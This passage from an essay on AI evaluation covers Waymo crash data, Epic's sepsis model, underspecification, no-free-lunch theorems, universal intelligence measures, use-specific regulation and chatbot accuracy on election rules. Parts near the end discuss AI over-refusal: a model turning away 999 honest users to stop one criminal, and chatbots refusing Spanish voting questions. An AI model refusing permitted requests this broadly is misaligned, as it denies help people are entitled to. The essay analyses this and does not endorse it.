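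Waymo has expanded its operating domain slowly. According to IIHS, its public service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. At each step, most of the miles still came from cities where it had operated longer, and a serious problem in the new city could emerge while few cars were there.

How far the old cities' record applies to a new one is a practical question for insurers, who must set a price before the first claim. Their usual method is to forecast a city's claim rate as

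Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average over all cities), with Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the number of miles in that city. K is large when each city's record is noisy and small when the cities truly differ. If K were 20 million miles (an invented figure), a city with 5 million miles would get a Z of 0.2, and the forecast would come mostly from the other cities. With 60 million miles, Z would be 0.75.

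Jang objects that this formula assumes that cities are interchangeable and that the driver never changes. Neither assumption holds for driverless taxis. Software trained mostly on Phoenix streets might do worse on San Francisco's denser grid, and each new release is in effect a new driver. Many releases drove Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so the total reflects their average performance and not exactly that of the release on the road today. Jang's model therefore has separate terms for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. It also draws more on data from cities with similar streets, since downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs.

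Waymo's experience is good evidence about the cities it serves, but weaker evidence about the next city it enters. Jang fitted the model to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. The weight on a city's own record was between 0.12 and 0.46, so every forecast depended mainly on the pooled record. Jang also estimated that it would take data from about twelve cities to test whether borrowing from similar cities beats simpler methods.

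The crash record also can't show how accurately Waymo's tests predicted crash rates, because Waymo compares its crashes with human crashes, not with a rate its tests predicted beforehand. It does show that the cars that passed the tests weren't dangerous in these cities.

### A sepsis alarm that fell short

Both the maker's figures and later results are available for the sepsis alarm. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and doctors need to treat it quickly. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, the model was based on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

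Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the alert setting studied, it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. An alarm would have helped most when doctors hadn't given antibiotics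 in time, but the model identified only 183 such patients with sepsis.

A new population of patients may not explain all of this. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients. In terms of the formula, Epic had chosen a different R. The model could do well on Epic's measure by detecting signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, especially since antibiotics were one of its inputs.

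Epic replied that hospitals could set a higher alert threshold, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more than 67% of cases. The AUC wouldn't change, because it takes every threshold into account.

The model's performance also depended on the patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested the old model at four health systems using the same definition of sepsis, and the AUC still ranged from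 0.65 to 0.84, so differences in definition can't explain the spread.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses a different kind of model, addresses the earlier criticisms of the method, and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. The main purpose of the 2026 study was to test this version in live use, on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it first. The alert threshold below is the score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

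| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the forecast was about right. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alarms. Although MetroHealth has the highest AUC, a larger share of its alarms are false than at Oregon, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count came back, since Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

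The study can't show how much tuning helped, because every site had tuned the model. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86, which suggests the new model is much better even without tuning.

That figure counts each hospital stay as one instance and uses the highest relevant score. Tuttle and colleagues then assessed the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On the same patients, the AUC fell to 0.62, and false alarms rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. When they silenced the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance. The hourly figures matter more to a nurse who has to respond to each alarm. The AUC per stay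 is useful for deciding which patients to put on a watchlist.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The taxis and the sepsis alarm both fit the conditions for task-specific testing. Waymo keeps its cars on the kinds of street it has prepared them for. Epic's first forecast failed at hospitals that had different patients and needed a different definition of sepsis, although the task had the same name. Two systems can't show how often this happens, and these two aren't a random sample. Waymo is the only driverless taxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the same crash rates for its competitors.

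### Equal scores, different behaviour

A developer can define the task correctly, test on the right kind of data and still be unable to tell a robust model from a fragile one. This happens when the training process could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data, and the developer gets one of them more or less by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

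To demonstrate it, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same code, changing only the random numbers at the start. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With a standard deviation that large, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about ten points apart. Accuracy on the standard test barely predicted which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures.

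The fall in the average is an ordinary effect of changed conditions, but the wider spread is the sign of underspecification. The paper contrasts underspecification with the failure of a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model with the best possible score on that test would have used the ink, so training more copies wouldn't have helped. With underspecification, some copies may be fine, but the usual test can't identify them.

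D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not in the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures from the new camera didn't explain the difference. Two of the versions gave risk estimates that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

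These experiments are from 2020, and today's models are far larger. The paper also tested a second image classifier, trained on many more pictures, and its copies also diverged on altered images. If two models of any size behave alike under the conditions of a test, that test can't show which will perform better under other conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model on particular groups, under deliberately changed conditions, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. For a single task, developers can often list the changes that matter. The retina researchers knew that clinics use different cameras, and they had 287 pictures from a fifth camera type to test on.

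## Why the method fails when the tasks are unknown

The retina researchers could stress-test their system because they knew that the change that mattered was a new type of camera, and they could find pictures taken with one. The makers of an office agent can't do this for requests that nobody has made yet. Bieger and colleagues argued in 2016 that, for this reason, task-specific evaluation doesn't apply to general-purpose systems.

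### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, Bieger and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. Task-specific evaluation suits a system if evaluators know how its task environment varies, or can control the variation well enough, and the system has no real need to adapt.
2. A general-purpose system must handle tasks that nobody knew about when its makers designed and tested it.
3. To handle such tasks, the system has to adapt, so it learns and changes over time.
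4. A general-purpose system therefore meets neither condition in premise 1, and task-specific evaluation doesn't suit it.

Premise 1 describes conditions under which the method works, but the conclusion depends on the stronger claim that it works *only* under those conditions. The formula for average performance mostly supports that claim. If the tasks are unknown, the evaluator lacks the set of problems M and their frequencies p, and often the scoring rule R, so the evaluator can't calculate the average. The evaluator could still make a good forecast if results on tested tasks predict results on untested ones, but results on the tested tasks alone can't show that they do.

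### No complete list of tasks

Before release, the office agent's makers could write a long list of requests, with contracts and spreadsheets near the top, but they probably wouldn't think of a farewell lunch for a colleague with a nut allergy. Making the list longer has limited value because, as Burden points out, the number of test cases needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. The depot's engineers had four variables, which gave 72 combinations. If office requests vary in ten features, each with three possible values, there are 59,049 combinations, and with twenty such features there are about 3.5 billion.

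In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much of human work existing tests for agents cover. They used a language model to match 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to two sets of categories from a US government database of occupations. One set covers domains of work, such as law or management, and the other covers skills, such as gathering information.

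| Benchmark | Kind of task | Number of tasks | Domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | General digital work | 16,833 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| WebShop | Web navigation | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| SWE-bench | Software engineering | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| GDPval | General digital work | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| All 43 together | | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

Adding more tasks of a familiar kind adds almost no coverage to a benchmark. GDPval, whose tasks come from experts in various occupations, has only 220 tasks but covers more domains than any other benchmark in the study. WebShop has over fifty times as many tasks and covers less than a fifth of the domains GDPval does. For the largest benchmarks, the researchers matched only a sample of tasks to categories, and stopped once further tasks added few new ones.

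Even 56.5% overstates coverage, because a category can count as covered when very few test tasks fall into it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never test haikus. Similarly, an evaluator might count "event planning" as covered after testing the office agent on conferences but never on a lunch where a guest has an allergy.

Thórisson and colleagues think the whole field could not agree on a single, very broad set of tests, because the set would have to suit every AI system and also distinguish between any two of them. They add that it would become obsolete as systems changed, and that developers would build specialized systems that do well on the tests and little else. This argument is good against a universal test but weaker against a broad test for one agent in one company, because that test doesn't need to rank every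 system.

### No frequencies

Nobody can count requests to the office agent before its release the way the depot's engineers can count parcels for a week. Evaluators therefore use substitutes for p, which can differ greatly from p itself. In the study by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

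Employment is a doubtful substitute for p, because programmers may give agents far more work than managers do. If so, a benchmark full of programming could be closer to actual use than the employment figures are. The study shows that tests and jobs have very different distributions, but it can't show which better matches what people ask agents to do.

The frequencies of different kinds of request matter within a single task too. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven models on coding problems, first with the original problem descriptions and then with requests worded more like those of real users. All seven solved fewer problems with the realistic requests, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. The success rate fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points for bug fixes but only 3.7 for new features, so an evaluator couldn't apply a single correction to the old scores. A company where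 80% of requests are bug fixes and the rest are new features should expect a drop of about 8 points, compared with about 5 if only 20% are bug fixes.

Once an agent is in use, its operator can log the requests it receives and estimate p from the log. This is an improvement, and it is how Musa's operational profiles worked. But the log covers only past requests, and the staff may make different ones as they find out what the agent can do.

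### Often no scoring rule

Sometimes the evaluator can score a task that nobody foresaw. If an employee asks why a spreadsheet doesn't add up, the explanation is either right or wrong. The farewell lunch is harder to score. Anyone can check the menu for nuts, but the evaluator must also judge whether the agent should have asked before spending 400 euros, and whether it should have told the guest of honour. The organiser may have no opinion on these points until the agent has acted.

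*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of systems for office work, describes how this difficulty limits the tests. Tasks written by experts have the most precise requirements. Tasks taken from real requests keep the original material, but they cover only what the data source contains and what remains after filtering. In a simulated workplace, evaluators can examine what an agent did, but only to the extent that they can verify the final state of the files and applications.

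The lack of R also affects M. Evaluators tend to leave out tasks they can't score, and Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the skew towards programming, where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. The missing tasks are therefore probably not a random selection. They include many where people would disagree about what a good result is.

### Winning at chess and behaving well

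Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, made a related argument about safety, which depends mostly on R. They start with a toaster. Its designers imagine how bread will react to the heating element, and they build the toaster for that. If someone puts cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire, because the designers weren't thinking about cloth.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, already goes beyond this design method. There are far too many chess positions for programmers to choose a move for each, and a program limited to moves its programmers thought of couldn't have played better than they did. They had to give up predicting what it would do in a given position. But they could still be confident that its moves would tend to lead to a win, and the rules of chess define a win for every possible game. In terms of the formula,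 they had an R that covered all of M, including positions no one had ever seen.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that when a system works across thousands of contexts, including some nobody has imagined, there may be no simple way to describe good behaviour in terms of actions. Emailing a whole company, for example, can be harmless or disastrous depending on the context. Designers therefore have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, such as not harming people, and the system has to work out what the consequences of its actions will be. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that it is no longer possible to check for safe behaviour in every context, and that someone has to verify what the system is trying to do.

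In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky compare guaranteeing that an AI will behave ethically on unforeseen problems to an engineer promising that an aircraft is very safe while having no idea how it will fly. They admit that this sounds bad, but see no other kind of guarantee for a system that solves such problems. Inspecting its design might show that it was searching for ethical solutions, but not which ones it would find.

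The argument is convincing as a case against relying on a list of approved actions, but less convincing as a claim that local checks are useless. A company can block the office agent from deleting databases or paying invoices without approval, and those blocks work whatever the task is. But they protect only against harms that somebody thought of. An agent that emails everyone invited a guest list with notes on each person's medical needs hasn't broken either rule. The proposed remedy is also limited by the state of interpretability research, because researchers can't yet directly read what a model is trying to do.

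### What the untested share does to the average

Suppose that an evaluator does have a good scoring rule and has tested the office agent on tasks that make up 70% of its use. The other 30% is the *untested share*, written u. Overall performance is then

Φ = (1 − u) × T + u × U

where T is the average score on the tested tasks and U is the average on the untested ones. If T is 95%, the tested tasks contribute 0.7 × 95, or 66.5 percentage points. U could be anything from 0 to 100%, so Φ lies somewhere between 66.5% and 96.5%.

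| Untested share, u | Lowest possible Φ | Highest possible Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.25% | 95.25% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 97.5% |

The width of the range always equals u, so more tests of the same tasks don't narrow it. They improve only the estimate of T. Increasing the number of random test cases from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the margin of error on T from about 1.35 points to about 0.14, but the range is still 30 points wide.

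Economists know this result from surveys in which some people don't answer. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, show that if an outcome lies between 0 and 1 and is missing for some fraction of a population, the data alone can narrow the average only to an interval as wide as that fraction. They call this an *identification problem*, meaning one that a larger sample doesn't reduce. In the US survey they cite, more than 40% of the answers on income are missing, and interviewing more people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow the interval. That would take a different kind of data or an added assumption.

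For the office agent, Φ is more uncertain than the table suggests, because the evaluator cannot know u without knowing p. If the evaluator knows only that u is between 10% and 50%, Φ could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%.

The low end of these ranges is far-fetched, because an agent that succeeds on 95% of a wide variety of tasks is unlikely to fail at every other task. Dominitz and Manski use the word "nihilist" for people who ignore credible information in this way. But they are just as critical of the common opposite assumption, that missing cases resemble the observed ones, which here would give a Φ of exactly 95%. They prefer to assume a limit on how far the two groups can differ. If the agent's score on untested tasks is at most ten points below its score on tested ones, Φ lies between 92% and 96.5%, a range narrow enough to be useful. The forecast then depends on whether ten points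 is a reasonable limit, which depends on how well the agent's performance carries over from tested tasks to untested ones.

Choosing between two agents requires the same assumption. Suppose agent A scores 95% on the tested tasks and agent B scores 90%. With u at 0.3, A's lead on those tasks gives it a 3.5-point advantage overall, so B is the better choice if it beats A by more than 11.7 points on the untested tasks. That could easily happen if A's developers had concentrated on the kinds of task tested.

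If even one task is untested, evaluators can't guarantee a worst-case score above 0 without assuming something about that task.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

If evaluators can't observe p and instead treat all possible tasks as equally likely, no method does better on average than any other, according to the no-free-lunch theorems.

For example, suppose the agent will either succeed or fail on each of two untested tasks, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent did before. An evaluator who predicts two successes will be right about both tasks in one outcome, about one task in two outcomes, and about neither in the last, for an average of one correct prediction out of two. Every other prediction, including two failures, has the same average. The agent's 95% record on earlier tasks doesn't help the evaluator predict these results, because the assumption of equal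 likelihood rules out any connection between those tasks and these.

Researchers often choose among methods by *cross-validation*, holding back some of the data and picking the method that does best on it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that does worst. Over all possible problems, counting only cases outside the data, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. On this assumption, a manager who bought the office agent with the lowest test score would do as well as one who bought the agent with the highest.

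Hernández-Orallo argues that real problems are unlikely to meet the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorems. Igel and Toussaint state those conditions exactly in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If every problem in a finite set of search problems is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average if and only if the set also includes every reshuffling of each problem. For the problem of finding the highest point on a map, the set would have to include, for every real landscape, all the maps made by cutting it into tiny squares and rearranging them. Real hills have slopes, so going uphill usually helps a climber find a high point, but on the rearranged maps it is no better than wandering.

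Experiments also support the reply. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained models to compress real data sets, and the data compressed well. Almost all data sets drawn at random from all possible ones cannot be compressed much, because they have no patterns. The real data sets also share some structure, since networks designed for photographs could find patterns in tables about online advertising and airline delays.

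Wolpert accepts that the real world may not be uniform, and says that the theorems were never meant to recommend a uniform distribution. But he argues that non-uniformity alone isn't enough to justify choosing a method, which requires an argument for a particular distribution that favours it. This seems right, and it limits how much Hernández-Orallo's reply can help an evaluator. The reply gives good reason to expect some carry-over from tested tasks to untested ones, but not any particular amount. The theorems show that any forecast about a general-purpose system's untested tasks relies on an assumption about p, though they don't show that testing such a system is hopeless.

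### Weighting tasks by simplicity

The best-known attempt to supply that assumption from theory is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they took the range to be every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward in it is limited. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. As Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, note, no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many whole numbers, so any test this general has to favour some environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones:

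Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

The formula has the same form as Φ and supplies the three missing inputs. M is the set of all these environments, 2^(−K) replaces p, and R is the reward that each environment gives. The formula also produces sensible results in some cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it can play only chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions lead to reward scores higher.

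No program can compute K in general, so evaluators can only approximate the measure. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Dominitz and Manski reply that they know of no serious grounds for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. An office full of people would presumably take a very long program to describe, so the measure gives it almost no weight, and a manager choosing an office agent learns little from the result.

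The more damaging objection is that an environment's weight depends on the choice of *reference machine*, an idealised computer that fixes what counts as a program. The length of a program depends on the language, so K varies with the machine. Any such machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. That change hardly matters for many purposes, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

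Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any strategy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes under some choice of weights that the theory allows. The proof gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen strategy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Conversely, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible score with one reference machine can score close to the lowest with another. The paper calls the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

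The weights in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural machine, which a defender would need in order to exclude the unnatural ones. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but according to Leike and Hutter, this failed because the averages it required don't exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

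Legg and Joel Veness were more hopeful in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They agreed that there is no canonical machine and that the choice of machine can change the results for agents of limited power, but they still expected to build a useful test. They suggested that a complex machine, if used, should resemble the structure of the real world. The advice is sensible, but an evaluator who follows it has to decide what the real world is like and which parts of it matter, which is the original problem of specifying p.

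### Systems that learn and systems that stay the same

Bieger and colleagues were writing about systems that keep learning while in use. Many of today's models stop learning after training, and their connection strengths, called *weights*, stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Some of the 2016 argument therefore doesn't apply to them.

If a system's weights change in use, earlier test results may no longer apply to it. An office agent that passed its tests in March might have learned bad habits from the staff by June. It might also have lost an old skill while learning a new one, a common problem in learning systems called catastrophic forgetting. Bieger and colleagues also wanted assurance that such a system would adapt its behaviour to new situations without changing its basic values. If the weights are fixed, an evaluator can test the same model again next year and add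 the new results to the old ones.

Premise 3 still matters, however. Burden points out that language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the request, without changing their weights. The office agent might also keep notes on how each manager likes reports and read them before it starts work. It then behaves differently in June than in March because its input is different. Formally, π stays the same and the notes become part of the problem μ. This makes M larger, since the evaluator has to consider every request with every set of notes the agent might have accumulated.

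The rest of the argument doesn't depend on learning. The makers of a model with fixed weights still can't list its tasks or their frequencies, and the calculation with u is the same whether or not the system learns. Premise 2 alone accounts for most of the problem, and premise 3 adds to it.

### Who knows the task, and when

Premise 2 also combines two situations that call for different responses. The makers of an office agent may not know that a law firm will use it to shorten leases. But the firm knows this before it starts, and can test the agent on 200 of its own old leases, with its own lawyers as judges. For the firm, M, p and R all exist, so the ordinary method works. Wang, Selbst and colleagues' proposal to regulate particular uses relies on cases like this.

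Nobody knew the farewell lunch would be a task until an employee typed the request, so nobody could have tested the agent on it beforehand. The company can still limit what the agent may do without approval, and the employee can check the plan before the invitations go out. Checking works well when it is much easier than doing the task, as with a menu, but it works badly when the employee asked for help because the task was too hard and so can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

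The untested share of an agent's use varies a lot between companies. A company that uses the agent only for leases has almost no untested use, even though the agent is general. A company that invites its staff to ask for anything may have a large untested share that it can't reduce by testing beforehand. The 2016 argument is strong against the second company's tests but weak against the first's.

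### What the 2016 authors keep

Bieger and colleagues point out that a general-purpose system may need to learn one particular task, and that task-specific evaluation is then a good way to track its training. Suppose a company teaches the office agent to assign invoices to the right budget. Each week it tests the agent on 200 invoices drawn at random from the previous month, and the score rises from 70% to 82% to 91%. The company knows what the invoices look like, how common each sort is and which budget is correct, so it can treat the scores as good estimates of how often the agent assigns invoices correctly.

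They also accept that a fixed set of tests, like a standardised exam, can sometimes answer a particular question about a group of systems, but they call it futile to search for one set that measures everything about all of them. To find out how a system will cope with something new, they say, evaluators should measure how it adapts, which requires differently designed tests.

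## The case for testing each use instead of the general system

A law firm that uses an office agent only to shorten the text of leases can test it much as the depot tests its camera. Wang, Selbst and colleagues draw on cases like this to propose that regulators write most rules for specific uses of a general-purpose model and few for the model itself. Task-specific evaluation would still be possible, but people who know the task would do it instead of the developer.

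### What a known task gives the tester

Wang and colleagues start from how developers test a single-purpose system. The developers hold back some of the data they collected for training, along with the right answers, and count how often the finished system's answers match. Wang and colleagues think such a test has three useful properties. It is *targeted*, because the system was built for one purpose and the developers can measure how well it serves that purpose. It is *well-scoped*, because they can state which inputs the system will receive and cover them properly. And it is *reproducible*, because other evaluators with the same inputs, outputs and metrics will get the same result.

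In the formula for average performance, the target gives the scoring rule R and the scope gives the set of problems M. The frequencies p aren't on the list, but a known use gives those too. A law firm, for example, can count its leases.

General-purpose models lose all three properties, according to the paper. Developers train a language model to predict missing words, but a customer choosing an office agent doesn't much care how well it does that. So evaluators try to test broad abilities such as reasoning, using questions that are supposed to draw on them. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between these abilities and success at real tasks "often quite tenuous", because the questions seldom resemble what people use models for. The scope is no longer limited, because users can type anything. Results are also harder to reproduce, because customers adapt the model. When one firm adds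 two pages of instructions and another trains the model further on its own letters, the model behaves differently for each firm on what looks like the same task.

The claim about reproducibility is the least convincing. If an evaluator publishes the questions, the settings and the model version, others can repeat the test and get nearly the same score. They can't assume that the score holds for a customer who gives the model different instructions, but that is a problem of scope. The argument therefore depends on the missing target and the missing scope.

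The outcome also depends on the people around the system. Suppose an agent drops an important clause from 2% of the leases it shortens. At one firm, a partner reads every lease before it goes out and catches nine in ten of these errors, so 0.2% of clients get a defective lease. A website that sends the agent's leases straight to tenants passes on the full 2%. A test of the model alone would give the same figure for both. Wang and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for judging a system without its surroundings, and they think it is almost unavoidable for anyone who evaluates only the underlying model.

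### Rules for uses

Single-purpose systems for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help to make decisions about people, so lawmakers could write common rules for them, for example against discrimination. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such shared purpose. The same model may include unsuitable content in a children's story, invent facts or leak a client's secrets in a legal document, or leave security holes in code. A rule that covers every use has to ignore these details and rely mostly on technical criteria, such as the amount of computation used to train the model.

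Wang and colleagues think these technical features are poor proxies for danger. A limit based on computation can miss a small model that produces large amounts of misinformation while covering a large, harmless climate model. Such a limit also encourages evasion, as happened when the European Union based its rules on genetically modified crops on one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can give crops the same commercial traits, with risks that may be as great or greater.

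The paper applies the same reasoning to California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the harm depends on who uses the model, how a customer builds it into a product and what checks the customer's organisation has.

Testing at the point of use has its own drawbacks. If the law firm tests its agent on 200 old leases and the agent handles 95% correctly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a bad agent, but scoring 200 leases takes a lot of lawyers' time, which a two-person practice may not have. Firms with the same use could share a test, though each would still have to check that its own leases resemble the shared ones. A firm also can't repair a fault in a model it rents.

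Wang and colleagues still hold developers responsible, because there are few developers and everyone downstream depends on their models. But they expect blame to be hard to assign. American product law separates a component from the product that contains it, whereas further training changes the model itself, so a court may struggle to determine whose change led to the harm.

### When the danger is outside the model

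*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reaches a similar conclusion about misuse. Its main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening something harmful. The email itself is ordinary. It might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask her to open the attached plan. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never receives. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

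A marketing department and a criminal can send a model the same request, word for word, and the right response depends on which of them sent it. An evaluator who has only the text can't score the answer, which limits what any test of the model alone can establish. If one such request in 1,000 came from a criminal, a model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest users to stop one criminal.

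Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to disinformation, since a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They would put most defences where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They would still test models adversarially, but mainly as an early warning of what attackers can now do.

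Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. The essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. They also think it makes sense to study models when the danger is that people rely on wrong answers. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Given the exceptions they accept, their position is fairly close to Cullen's.

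The phishing argument is somewhat weaker for agents. A chatbot that drafts one email receives very little context. An agent that also builds a fake login page and collects the passwords has evidence of fraud in its inputs, so an evaluator can score what it does without knowing who the user is. But a careful criminal can split the work among several agents so that none of them receives the whole task.

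### Chatbots and voting rules

In the autumn of 2026, several organisations tested chatbots on one use, helping Americans with the midterm elections. This use suits a task-specific test because election offices publish the rules, so most questions about how to vote have a right answer. A broad test of knowledge would be a poor substitute. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of six models, points out that the rules differ from state to state and often from county to county, and can change between elections.

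The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the interim results, which cover 151,872 answers about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. This gave them a reasonable M and a rough idea of p, although people may ask chatbots longer questions than they type into a search box.

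In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or got a fact wrong. Under a different scoring rule, which is closer to what voters care about, 5.9% could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. A single error rate for "AI chatbots" would therefore mislead nearly everyone who used it to choose one. Results also varied by language, with refusals, errors or blanks making up 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish and 14% of responses to the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't send anyone to the wrong polling station, but it doesn't help them vote either,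 so the evaluator has to decide how to score it.

There was also a dispute over whether the interface in the test had the same safeguards as the one voters use. A company's app might add instructions, a web search and links to official sites to a model, while its interface for software developers might leave some of them out. An evaluator using the developer interface could test the model fairly and still learn little about the app. To test a use, evaluators therefore need to ask realistic questions through the same interface as the users, and test again when the company changes the product.

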